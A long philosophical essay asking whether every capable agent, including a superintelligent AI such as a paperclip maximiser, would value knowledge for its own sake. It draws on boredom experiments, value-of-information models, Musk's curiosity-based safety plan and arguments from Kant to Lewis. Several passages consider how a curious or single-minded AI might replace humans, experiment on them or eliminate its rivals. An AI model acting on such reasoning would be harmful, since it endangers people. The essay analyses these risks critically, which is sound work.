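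In games that left students six choices to make, those who were more bored tried the less familiar machine more often. In games with a single choice, where they couldn't use anything they learned, the relation was not statistically significant. This is how an efficient searcher would behave, except that trying an unfamiliar slot machine didn't bring the students any closer to the video. Geana and colleagues infer that people form a general estimate of how good the alternatives are and apply it even where it's irrelevant. The inference is a little indirect, because they report that the coming task affected boredom and that boredom was associated with exploring, but don't separately compare how much each group explored.

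All this is evidence about behaviour and feeling in one species, and weaker evidence about final values. Geana and colleagues think it is reasonable to suppose that seeking information has acquired "its own value, independent of immediate reward", but people could still value it for the reward it brings later. A student who quits an easy game might love learning for its own sake, or might just want an unpleasant feeling to stop.

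### Boredom as the value of looking elsewhere

Agrawal and colleagues used these experiments as part of the evidence for a mathematical model. The agent in their model values each action at its expected reward plus the value of the information it brings. They break that second value into two factors:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much better the agent expects to choose after seeing the result. Need is how often it expects to face the same choice again, with later occasions counting for less. They propose that boredom reflects this value, so people get bored as learning about the alternatives becomes more valuable.

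In their main simulation, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and each round its value rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, whether or not the agent is looking. At first the agent keeps taking the sure 1. Its best guess of the other option's value stays at 0, but the range of possible values widens. The chance that the other option is worth more than 1 is 25% after two rounds and about 40% after sixteen.

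The agent loses 1 on average by looking, because it gives up a sure 1 for something with an expected value of 0. If the value turns out to be high, the agent can stay with the new option, and if not, it can go back. After two rounds, this freedom to switch is worth an average of 0.25 for each later round, so looking is worthwhile only if more than four later rounds remain. After sixteen rounds, it is worth about 1.17 for each later round, so one later round is enough to make up the loss. The agent therefore turns away from a task that is as good as it always was. Agrawal and colleagues also found that their simulated agents, like people, explored more when more rounds remained.

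The simulation supports Tyler's claim about behaviour. An agent that cares only about its total payoff will still leave a reliable option from time to time, provided that the alternatives keep changing and it has time to use what it learns. This reason for the behaviour applies to many agents. But the simulated agent is a few lines of arithmetic, and nobody supposes that it suffers from receiving a guaranteed payoff of 1, so it is also an example of the behaviour without any apparent feeling.

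Agrawal and colleagues assume that human boredom reflects the calculation of the value of information. They say this is hard to test, because people's reports of their own boredom may not reveal the process that produces it. They also mention an awkward result from another laboratory, where a task meant to bore people raised their reported fatigue more than a task meant to be effortful. The value of information can't be calculated exactly in most situations, so if the brain calculates it at all, it probably uses a shortcut. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli, in *Same Same but Different*, likewise suggest that boredom evolved to drive exploration, and say it occurs when little difference remains between the reward people expect and the reward they get.

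Information in the model is valuable only because it helps with later choices, so none of this makes exploration a final value. Agrawal and colleagues also note that models of this kind usually treat goals as particular to each agent and don't explain where they come from. They cite a finding that people are less bored by the same task when their performance earns money for charity. A paperclip maximiser might similarly not be bored by a repetitive job that would bore a human, because every repetition produces a paperclip.

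### Learn or lose

The psychological models concern one agent and its tasks, while a commenter under *Value is Fragile* argues from competition between agents. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky's evolutionary story explains how a mind might end up with no objection to repetition, but doesn't address the claim that such a mind would lose to its rivals. The commenter suspects that Yudkowsky is picturing an AI that becomes powerful so quickly that it has no rivals.

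The commenter argues that an animal has to learn if it lives a long time in changing surroundings and its parents can't pass on what they know, and that the animals that get bored tend to be those that have to learn. The commenter concedes that the condition about parents is difficult to apply to machines, but the one about changing surroundings applies easily, because intelligent agents change the world they live in. As long as several of them compete, each keeps changing the conditions the others face, and only those that go on learning will stay powerful. If a paperclip maximiser settled on the perfect factory in 2100, its rivals might have better factories and own all the steel by 2150. The commenter therefore does not fear a world ruled by paperclip makers, provided competition continues.

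The commenter also compares two ways of arriving at powerful minds. Let X be the set of minds that could evolve in competition with others and come to dominate humanity. Let Y be the set of value systems that might result if people tried to list human final values and fix them permanently in a machine. If f counts the members of a set that we would not find repugnant, then the commenter's estimate is:

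f(X)/|X| ≫ f(Y)/|Y|

The commenter claims that a far larger share of the competitors would be acceptable. On this view, people should study how competition produced intelligence, curiosity and affection, then try to preserve those conditions in the future. The commenter calculates neither side of the inequality, so it is an opinion.

The argument about learning is better, but the commenter concludes too quickly that constant learning will be necessary "and so will be boredom". An agent loses to its rivals because of what it does, whatever its motives. A paperclip maximiser that kept estimating the value of information would notice its rivals' better factories, copy or improve on them, and stay in business. Competition would make it keep learning, but it would not get bored of paperclips or change its final value.

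Under hard competition, a love of discovery might even be a disadvantage. Suppose two otherwise equal companies can each earn the most by spending 5 per cent of their income on research. One does so, but the other spends 8 per cent because the people who run it love research. The extra 3 per cent brings in less than it costs, so over enough years the second company falls behind. The result may be different if neither company can tell what research will be worth, because a cautious company may spend only 1 per cent and miss everything important. So competition favours a love of discovery mainly among agents that calculate badly, and the agents in this debate are supposed to calculate very well.

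The condition that competition continues is also hard to meet. The commenter writes as though people only had to make sure of it, but a powerful agent would usually do better with fewer rivals, so it has a reason to end the competition if it can. It might defeat the others, or they might all agree to divide up the resources and stop competing. After that, an agent could settle into a routine without losing out to rivals, and what it did would depend on its original goals.

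### Would a curious machine keep us?

Elon Musk has made curiosity the basis of a plan for AI safety. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were probably less interesting than we are. He was still defending the idea in a video that circulated in early 2026. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* (The News) quotes his conclusion that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI".

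Musk explained it at more length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with that mission would want to see what becomes of humanity. He said that wiping us out would be "much less interesting" than watching us flourish. He loves Mars but finds it rather boring compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks.

Musk wants his company to build an AI, Grok, whose purpose is understanding, and he allowed that it might not keep to that purpose. He isn't relying on the claim that every capable agent will be curious. Tyler's instrumental curiosity would be no use to him, because an agent that studied people only as a means to something else would lose interest in them once it had learned what it needed. For the plan to work, the AI has to want knowledge for its own sake, and this desire has to favour living humans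 over everything else it could do with the same resources.

Patel focused on the second requirement. He said that humans are trying to understand the universe too, but they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. He asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, given what an AI could turn us into. Musk answered that we are more interesting than rocks. That is true, but the relevant comparison is with the most interesting thing a superintelligence could make from the same matter. If rocks score 1 for interest, humans 100 and that thing 500, a purely curious machine still has a reason to replace humans.

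Musk had a better answer when he compared what an AI would gain and lose by getting rid of humanity. It would gain only enough material for a minuscule increase in the number of robots, he said, and it would lose all the information about how humans might have developed. Another batch of identical robots would teach it almost nothing. This gives a curious machine some reason not to wipe us out, as long as it expects to learn more from us than from any other use of the Earth. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot.

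Even a machine that found people endlessly fascinating would have little reason to keep eight billion of them alive and free. It might learn nearly as much from a few thousand people, or from detailed records and simulations, and use the rest of the planet's resources to build telescopes. Being interested in people also doesn't imply being kind to them. Historians find the Black Death fascinating, and a machine that wanted to know how people behave in a plague could start one. Keeping humanity safe and prosperous would be the efficient way to satisfy the machine's curiosity only if it learned the most from safe and prosperous people.

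Musk replied to the point about chimpanzees that humans could have exterminated them but have set up protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. That adds concern for humans to the machine's values, and this concern would then be its reason to preserve humans, where Musk had earlier relied on curiosity.

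## The case that reason itself gives every agent certain ends

Every capable agent may explore because exploration is useful or because it faces competition, but neither makes it want knowledge for its own sake. Some philosophers argue that an agent has certain ends just because it reasons, or just because it acts. If understanding were one of those ends, every rational agent would have that end, whatever motives evolution or its programmers had given it.

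Immanuel Kant is the best-known source of this idea, and he was aware of the mistake Yudkowsky describes. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks what right we could have to impose on every rational being a rule that may hold only under "the contingent conditions of humanity". He says that human feelings and propensities can never yield a law for all rational beings. So a Kantian can't argue from the pleasure people take in discovery, and has to start from what it is to be rational.

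### Happiness and neglected talents

Kant thinks we can safely attribute one end, happiness, to all rational beings that are "dependent", meaning roughly that they have needs and that what they feel shapes what they want. A being with needs wants to fare well, and by happiness Kant means the greatest possible welfare, both now and in the future. Every dependent rational being therefore wants happiness, and he says it does so by natural necessity.

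But this end comes from being needy rather than from being rational. A paperclip maximiser depends on steel and electricity, but it may feel nothing when it runs short, and it doesn't mind how its own life goes as long as there are plenty of paperclips. A defender could reply that happiness is only a name for getting what you want. Kant describes it in roughly this way in a later work on religion, as our inclinations brought together into a harmonious whole. In that case the maximiser wants happiness too, because it wants paperclips, but the claim that everyone wants happiness then doesn't identify any particular thing that anyone wants.

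Kant thought happiness too vague to give firm guidance, even to humans. In his examples, wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Someone who wishes for "much cognition and insight" might only see more sharply the evils he can't avoid, or gain new desires when the old ones are already trouble enough. You would have to be omniscient to be certain what would make you happy. So the wish for happiness gives nobody a guaranteed reason to want knowledge, let alone to want it for its own sake.

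Another argument in the same book gets closer to curiosity. A man has a talent, but he is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant tests such a policy by asking whether you could will that everybody followed it, as if it were a law of nature. He thinks a world in which everyone let their talents rust could exist, and he cites the South Sea Islanders, whom he supposes to live for idleness and pleasure. But he denies that a rational being could will such a world. With a premise filled in from earlier in the book, his reasoning is:

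1. A rational being wills the means to its ends.
2. Developed faculties are useful for all kinds of possible ends.
3. A rational being therefore wills the development of all its faculties.
4. It therefore can't will that everyone should neglect theirs.

The ability to investigate and understand things is surely one of these faculties, so step 3 comes close to the claim that every rational agent wants to learn. Kant also had a sound reason for thinking that some learning is useful whatever you want. He remarks that parents have their children learn many things because they can't tell which ends the children will later adopt. Bostrom makes much the same point about means that serve many ends. Like Bostrom, Kant saw that skill in choosing means serves good and bad ends equally well. He says that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth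 as instructions.

The mistake in step 3 is the word "all". A girl who could become a fine violinist, translator or high jumper can't spend the same hours on both the violin and Russian. The parents wanted breadth because they didn't know the child's future ends. The argument values faculties only because they are "serviceable", and an agent that already knows what it wants can develop only the faculties that serve that end. A paperclip maximiser would study metallurgy and neglect any gift it had for music. Allen Wood, who translated and edited the *Groundwork*, adds in a note that this kind of test can only rule out particular policies, and can't produce a positive duty such as developing your talents.

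Wood's note also points to a better argument. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, a later book, Kant bases the duty on the principle that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He defends that principle in the *Groundwork* by arguing that each of us necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. Rational nature is therefore an end for everyone, and someone who neglects his own capacities fails to treat it as one. On this argument, developing your mind is worth more than anything you then produce with it.

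It is far from obvious that every rational being sees its existence in this way. Kant says it first of humans, and he calls the extension to other rational beings a "postulate", to be supported later in the book. The paperclip maximiser looks like a counterexample, since it would melt itself down if that meant more paperclips in total. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must also value their own capacity to set ends, because that capacity is what makes the ends worth pursuing. But the maximiser need not think that paperclips are worthwhile because it chose them. It might think they are worthwhile anyway, or it might make them without having any opinion about their worth.

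Kant's conclusion is also about what a rational being ought to will. He says that an imperative applies to a will that doesn't always do a thing just because it recognises the thing as good. So the man who neglects his talent isn't a counterexample, because he is a rational being who falls short. A very clever machine might fall short too.

### What a rational person wants whatever else he wants

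In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls made a similar claim with a more practical purpose. He wanted to compare how well off people are without first deciding which ways of life are best. Section 15 introduces "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else he wants. Those that society distributes are rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income and wealth, and Rawls later adds a sense of one's own worth. He argues that people's plans of life differ, but that someone with more of these goods can generally carry out his plan more successfully, whatever it is. He concludes that every rational person would prefer more of them to less.

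Rawls used the list in a thought experiment in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their own talents, social position or aims. They are like Kant's parents, except that the ends they don't know are their own, so it makes sense for them to want all-purpose means. Rawls doesn't include knowledge among the goods that society distributes, but he counts intelligence and imagination as natural primary goods, which society affects less directly.

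Three critics soon argued that the list was less neutral than it looked: Michael Teitelman in *The Limits of Individualism* (1972), Adina Schwartz in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) and Thomas Nagel in *Rawls on Justice* (1973). Nagel argued that primary goods help with many plans but are less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. For example, a man may want to live in a village where the families farm the land in common and nobody is much richer than anybody else. A larger income for himself doesn't help him get this, and larger incomes for his neighbours may put an end to it, because they may buy their own tractors and fence off their fields.

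Rawls answered the simpler case of a monk under a vow of poverty. The monk may not want more wealth, but nobody will force him to accept it, and someone who doesn't yet know whether he will be a monk does better to keep the option of having it. This answer doesn't help the villager, whose problem is what other people do with their share.

Rawls replied to all three critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), and over the following years he changed the basis of the list. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he admitted that the original had left unclear whether primary goods depended only on facts of human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the second answer, and primary goods became the things that free and equal citizens need in order to develop a sense of justice and to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good. This gives the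 list a firmer basis, but it requires giving up the claim that any rational being would want these things. The argument would not apply to a being that had no sense of justice and didn't care to develop one.

In section 65, Rawls discusses something much closer to boredom, but he presents it as a law of human psychology and doesn't claim that it holds for all rational beings. His "Aristotelian Principle" says that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. For example, someone who plays both chess and draughts well will generally prefer chess. Rawls suggests that complex activities please us because they satisfy a desire for variety and novelty and leave room for surprise and invention. He thinks natural selection probably explains the principle, which is close to Yudkowsky's account of where boredom came from.

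Rawls then imagines an exception, a man who is clever enough to support himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee but who enjoys only counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-kept lawns. Rawls says we would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis that made him avoid people. But if this really is his nature and nobody can change it, then counting grass is good for him, and a rational plan for his life would centre on it. So although Rawls gave the most influential modern account of what every rational person wants, he did not consider this man irrational.

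### What anyone who acts must value

Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, tried to get more out of less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he starts from something that no agent can consistently deny, which is that it acts for purposes:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
3. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
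4. I must therefore claim a right to them.
5. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other such agent.

He defines freedom as controlling what you do by your own unforced choice, with knowledge of the relevant circumstances. Well-being includes life, health, and things that improve a person's ability to act, such as education. If the argument works, every agent must therefore value some knowledge.

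Most critics have attacked step 4. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), objected that needing something doesn't entail a right to it. Gewirth answered that the agent makes the claim from its own point of view, as a demand it can't avoid making if it takes its purposes seriously. For curiosity, however, step 3 is the important one. The premises show that freedom and well-being have instrumental value for every agent, but not that they have final value.

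A paperclip maximiser could accept the first three steps without changing. Bostrom expects that agents which place no final value on their own survival will still try to survive in most circumstances, because they can do more for their goals by staying around. But he adds that a program able to copy itself or move between machines has little reason to care about any particular body. It does have reason to protect its goal. If it could hand its work to a better machine with the same goal, its own freedom and well-being would no longer matter to it, so these "necessary goods" are not necessary for some agents.

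A follower of Gewirth can reply that these goods still differ from ordinary means. As Kant observed, we can always escape a rule about means by giving up the end, so someone who no longer wants to sail can stop learning knots. But an agent can't give up all its ends and still be an agent, so it will need whatever acting requires for as long as it acts. This is a fair point, and it explains why the desire for freedom would be so much more widespread than the desire to learn knots. But a means doesn't become an end just because an agent can't do without it. The argument also doesn't establish how much of these goods an agent needs, since a device whose only purpose was to switch itself off would need to be free, alive and well informed for only about a second.

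### Acting in order to understand yourself

David Velleman's argument comes closer than any of these to showing that every agent would be curious. According to the publisher's description of *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he holds that acting for reasons depends on action having a "constitutive aim", something that counts as success in action as such. An aim is constitutive of an activity if you can't do the activity without having that aim. Paul Katsafanas uses chess as an example. Playing chess involves trying to checkmate your opponent, or at least to get a draw, so someone who makes legal moves without that aim isn't playing chess.

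Velleman thinks the constitutive aim of action is self-understanding. The argument, in outline, is:

1. Behaviour is an action only if it has the aim that is constitutive of action.
2. That aim is to understand what one is doing.
3. Anyone who acts therefore aims to understand what they are doing.

His earlier book *Practical Reflection* (1989) gives an example. You are walking up Fifth Avenue when you suddenly realise that you don't know what you are doing. You know where you are but can't think why you are walking there, so you stop until you remember. Velleman takes this as a sign that you were trying all along to do something you could make sense of. In *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, where he answers critics, he says he borrows "making sense" from theoretical inquiry, in which what makes sense to someone is what they can explain. On his view, your reasons for doing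 something are the considerations that would let you explain it. A woman who thinks of herself as a loyal friend, and has just heard that her friend is in hospital, can explain a visit to the hospital much better than an afternoon at the races.

Philip Clark, in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, describes Velleman's strategy as Kantian. Velleman claims that the demands of reason are part of the point of view of anyone deciding what to do, because everyone who occupies it shares the motive of self-understanding. He does not claim that these demands are part of the fabric of the world. If he is right, nothing could be an agent without desiring a certain kind of explanation.

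This would be a very narrow kind of curiosity. It concerns only your own conduct, so you could satisfy it while taking no interest in stars, beetles or other people. It also gives no support to boredom, and may even favour routine. A man who has eaten porridge every morning for thirty years knows why he is eating it, but he would have to work out why he suddenly wanted something else. A paperclip maximiser would understand itself more easily than most agents, because it could explain everything it did by the expected number of paperclips.

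There is also some doubt about whether the argument works. Katsafanas asks why we should think that action has constitutive features at all. Chess has them because it is a game defined by rules, with clear criteria for winning and losing, but nobody drew up rules for action. Clark grants, for the sake of argument, Velleman's whole theory of reasons, on which your reasons are whatever would make your action intelligible. He argues that it still doesn't follow that everyone who has reasons shares one particular motive.

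### The shmagent

In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) raised a more general objection, which has become the standard one. He imagines a creature that hears the whole argument and is unmoved. It says that it may not count as an agent unless it aims at self-understanding, but it doesn't see why it should want to be an agent. It is content to be a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks the constitutive aim. Similarly, if you tell two children that they aren't really playing chess because neither is trying to win, they may answer that they like their own game better. You would then have to give them a reason to play chess. So the constitutive aim has authority over the shmagent only if the shmagent already has a reason to be an agent, and that reason would have to come from somewhere else.

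Defenders of Velleman's approach most often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. The children can stop playing, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and so is already an agent. Velleman's own answer is that the aim is self-endorsing, since a creature that seeks to understand itself can make good sense of its seeking. This is weak, because you can understand why you have a desire and still think it is pointless. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection because they have misidentified the source of the aim's authority, which he says doesn't depend on self-endorsement at all.

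Hille Paakkunainen gives the most straightforward reply in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018). She argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. As a rough parallel, a father has good reason to feed his child even if he had no reason to become a father.

Paakkunainen's reply seems right about authority, in that it allows the nature of agency to give agents reasons without a further argument that shmagents should become agents. But to know what powerful minds will care about, we need to know which of them are agents in Velleman's sense, and we can't learn that from any of these replies. A machine might predict the weather and the price of steel, plan decades ahead, and make trillions of paperclips, yet have no interest in understanding itself beyond what helps production. If Velleman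 is right, this machine doesn't act. "Every agent seeks self-understanding" is then true but doesn't apply to the machine, which still runs its factories. The reply from inescapability doesn't apply to it either, because that reply works against a creature that asks for reasons, and this machine never does. Whether we could regard such a machine as having goals at all is a further question, which depends on how we interpret other minds.

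### Hume's reply

David Hume denied that reason could supply ends for any agent. "'Tis not contrary to reason", he wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." He argued that reason discovers what is true and false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being some way, but a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can be neither true nor false and can't be contrary to reason. Hume allowed that a desire could be called unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake. You might want a drink from a glass that you wrongly believe contains gin, or choose a means that won't get you what you want. Even then, he said, it is strictly speaking the belief that is unreasonable.

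Hume also discussed curiosity, which he called the love of truth, and treated it as a passion like any other. He compared philosophy to hunting. A hunter enjoys the chase more than the meat, but he also needs to think his quarry is worth having, so he will happily walk for miles after partridges but takes no pleasure in shooting crows. Hume thought that scholars similarly enjoy the exertion and difficulty of their work but need some idea that the result is important, even if they care little about the people it would benefit. This explains how humans can love inquiry for its own sake while still needing to think it has some use, but it gives no reason to expect the same of other minds.

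In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit challenges this view with the case of the man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays. The man has no false beliefs or superstitions about Tuesdays, so Hume could not blame his preference on a mistake. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, the indifference is simply "a bare fact". Parfit still thought the preference irrational, because an ordeal's being far more painful is a strong reason not to choose it, and its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to choose it. If he is right, reason can condemn a basic preference, which Hume denied.

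Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She is a constructivist, so she thinks, roughly, that facts about reasons depend on what follows from within an agent's own point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* credits Rawls with introducing this approach into contemporary debate and lists both Kantian and Humean varieties. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that certain conclusions follow from every possible point of view. Street, a Humean, thinks that what follows depends on the values an agent happens to start with. She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose strange values survive any amount of information and clear thinking. The hardest one to accept is a perfectly consistent Caligula who enjoys torturing people. On her view, he has good reason to do it, and although we can hate what he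 does and try to stop him, we can't accuse him of an error in reasoning.

Street's strategy is partly to describe the eccentrics in more detail, because a character who sounds mad in one sentence may turn out to be only very unlike us. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two ways she does this for the Tuesday man. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he does all he can to get out of it. This looks less like one irrational man than like a new person who takes over the body once a week, and whom the others treat very badly. In the second, his attitude stays the same, so even on Tuesday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain. He feels it but stays calm and detached, like a Buddhist monk feeling the heat of burning coals. Street calls this character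 Indy and supposes that a bizarre evolutionary history made him detached once a week. Indy seems fairly sane, because on Tuesdays pain doesn't make him suffer.

Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, he would work out that it was Tuesday when he noticed that he had stopped minding pain. His preference follows a difference in how pain feels to him, which happens to coincide with Tuesdays. To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine that causes the Tuesday suffering would also make him believe it is Wednesday, so he couldn't detach himself from the pain. If Indy takes the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he takes the intense suffering because it will happen on a Tuesday, he seems just as irrational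 as Parfit said.

This is a good answer to Street's attempt to make the man look reasonable. It still ultimately relies on intuition, as Chappell says, and Humeans can discount that intuition, since we have never met anyone with such a preference and would expect it to strike us as mad. But the opposite intuition, that no basic preference could be irrational, is hardly more secure, and I doubt this case alone can settle the matter.

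Even if Parfit is right, his argument does little to show that every rational agent would be curious. The Tuesday man seems irrational because he cares about his own suffering except on one day of the week, although pain on that day is no different from pain on any other. The grass-counter and the paperclip maximiser make no such exception, because they have never valued knowledge for its own sake. To show that they are irrational, somebody would have to show that knowledge gives every agent a reason to want it, and an argument about arbitrary exceptions can't show that.

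Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that there are objective facts about what is worth wanting, and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. An agent could still be superb at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts, much as a colour-blind physicist can measure the wavelength of the light from a ripe tomato without seeing that it is red. Bostrom also suggests that a powerful system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to a human belief or desire, in which case it would have no beliefs through which the facts could motivate it. One of his imaginary machines wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Kant or Parfit might be able to prove that the machine was irrational, but it could be intelligent enough to understand the proof and still keep counting because it found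 the proof irrelevant to its goal.

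## The case that an agent with wholly alien ends could not be understood

Both sides of the dispute over the sand-counting machine assume that a machine could want to count sand. Some philosophers doubt this because they think we can describe something as wanting an end only if we can see what might be good about it.

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. The natural response is to look for what attracts him to it. He might see it as a symbol, find it delightful, or want something of his own. If he rejects every suggestion, nobody can tell what he means by "want". Anscombe calls it "fair nonsense" for him to reply that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire.

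Her requirement, in a passage quoted in Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), is that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong about the thing, as long as the good he sees in it really is one of the many forms of good. A woman who buys a forged Vermeer is mistaken about the painting, but we can still understand her wanting to own something beautiful.

Even so, the requirement has been heavily criticized, as Frey (2023) reports, because many philosophers think people often do things on purpose without seeing any good in them, as when a man kicks his broken printer. A defender can say that kicking it relieves his temper and that relief is a good. But then the man with the saucer can say that mud would relieve his craving, and the requirement excludes almost nothing.

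He also does nothing except talk, and Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. Suppose he drives to an estuary every night to fill saucers with mud, sells his house to buy more saucers, and refuses a better job because it is too far from the mud. We would not understand why he wants mud, but we could hardly doubt that he does. The same is true of a paperclip maximiser, which buys steel and guards factories as means to making paperclips. To deny that it wants paperclips, someone would have to show that we can't identify a desire without sharing or at least appreciating it.

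### From a stranger's words to shared values

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, tried to show something close to this. According to Hurley (2020), in *Davidson’s Debt to Anscombe*, he followed Anscombe in thinking that evaluative judgements partly make up a person's desires. His own argument starts from what he called radical interpretation, which means working out what a stranger believes, wants and means when you know none of these things at the start. Davidson's *Expressing Evaluations* outlines how an interpreter could do it:

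1. He finds out which of the stranger's sentences she would rather have true, without knowing what any of them mean.
2. The pattern of her preferences reveals her words for "not" and "and", and then how strongly she believes and desires each sentence.
3. He looks for what makes her believe particular sentences. If she believes one of them when it rains nearby, and only then, it probably means that it is raining.
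4. Once he knows what her sentences mean, he can read off what she believes and wants.

An interpreter can understand a speaker only if he assumes that she is largely consistent and mostly right about plain matters. If she might be wrong about the rain every time, he could never connect any of her sentences with rain. Davidson extends this assumption, called the principle of charity, to values. He says that the objects of a person's beliefs and values cause those beliefs and values, so the interpreter has to suppose that the same objects cause the speaker to think and want roughly what they cause him to think and want. Davidson concludes that creatures with thoughts, values and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us". If we could not even in principle understand a creature in this way, it would have no thoughts in our sense.

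The second step uses some arithmetic from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Let D(S) be how welcome it would be to learn that sentence S is true, with 0 for a sentence that is certain anyway. Then:

P(S) × D(S) + (1 − P(S)) × D(not-S) = 0

Davidson's example is a person who would be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. He would be far more upset to learn that the first was false than that the second was, because he was almost certain of the first. The method can also be applied to a paperclip maximiser. If "the factory will survive the night" and "a lorry will bring free wire tonight" each score 1, while their negations score −9 and −1/9, the equation gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The machine is therefore confident that the factory will survive and thinks the lorry is unlikely to come.

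The interpreter doesn't need to care about paperclips to do this calculation. Davidson says that theories of this kind restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not which particular preferences it has. The third step relies on shared beliefs about things like rain and lorries. By the fourth, the interpreter can find that the machine's favourite sentences are the ones that say there are more paperclips, and so identify an alien value using shared logic and shared facts. The maximiser may even be unusually easy to interpret, since Davidson thinks that the more rational an agent is, the more definitely we can say what it believes and wants.

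The argument is weakest where it extends the principle of charity from beliefs to values. Rain normally causes the belief that it is raining, but people often want things that don't exist yet, and those things can't have caused the desire. The interpreter identifies the desire from the sentence the person wants to be true, whose meaning the interpreter has already worked out.

Davidson allows for disagreement about values, provided there is a background of agreement. But in another essay, *The Objectivity of Values*, he treats a difference in values as a sign of bad interpretation if neither ignorance nor confusion explains it. By that standard, we must have misread any machine that understands everything we understand and still wants only paperclips. But there is an obvious third explanation for the difference, that an engineer built the machine to want paperclips.

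McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacked the principle even as it applies to beliefs. He argued that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, traditional doubts about whether we know the external world or other minds would not arise, which is absurd. A parallel argument can be made about values. If Davidson were right, we could prove that no machine could have wholly alien ends just by studying interpretation, without examining any machines. Davidson was willing to dismiss the sceptic, so he might have accepted this consequence too, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from the way people make sense of strangers.

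It is also unclear whose values the interpreter should assume. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that, on a common-sense understanding of charity, three interpreters with different desires and beliefs will interpret the same person in three ways. Suppose the paperclip maximiser interprets us charitably. It notices that humans have made billions of paperclips, and concludes that we share its main value and run hospitals to keep the paperclip workers healthy. We could make the same kind of mistake about the maximiser by assuming that it shares our values. Each side can safely assume much less about the other, including a grasp of simple logic and the belief that steel is hard.

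### One donation, two explanations

David Lewis, another American philosopher, required charity about desires for a different reason. He thought that without it, behaviour would fit far too many interpretations.

Suppose a woman sends £50 to a charity for a village she will never visit. The ordinary explanation is that she wants the villagers to have enough to eat. Suppose also that she assigns a utility of 1 to their being fed and 0 to their going hungry, and that she thinks the chance of their being fed is 0.8 if she sends the money and 0.5 if she keeps it. Sending it has an expected utility of 0.8 and keeping it has 0.5, so she sends it.

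The bizarre explanation is that she wants them to starve. She values their going hungry at 1 and their being fed at 0, but she believes that donations cause hunger, and puts the chance of hunger at 0.8 if she sends the money and 0.5 if she keeps it. The expected utilities are again 0.8 and 0.5, so she sends it. If the charity then posts her a photograph of a full granary, she sends more. Both explanations fit this, since she could take the photograph as evidence that the money is feeding people or as a sign of famine. Even if she tells us she hopes they are eating well, we can't conclude that the first explanation is right, because we still have to work out what she means by her words.

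Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives a general method for constructing rival interpretations of a person's behaviour. If two possible worlds are alike in everything the person observes and does but differ elsewhere, swapping the probabilities and values that an interpretation gives to these worlds leaves its predictions about behaviour unchanged. Any sensible interpretation therefore has perverse rivals that fit equally well. Lewis admits that his proof uses a very simplified picture of the mind, but he conjectures that a more realistic one would give the same result.

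Lewis proposed favouring interpretations on which people have attitudes "that we would deem reasonable" for someone who has lived their life, and on which they want fairly natural things. For example, we take a person to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis held that without some such presumption there would be no fact about what anyone wants.

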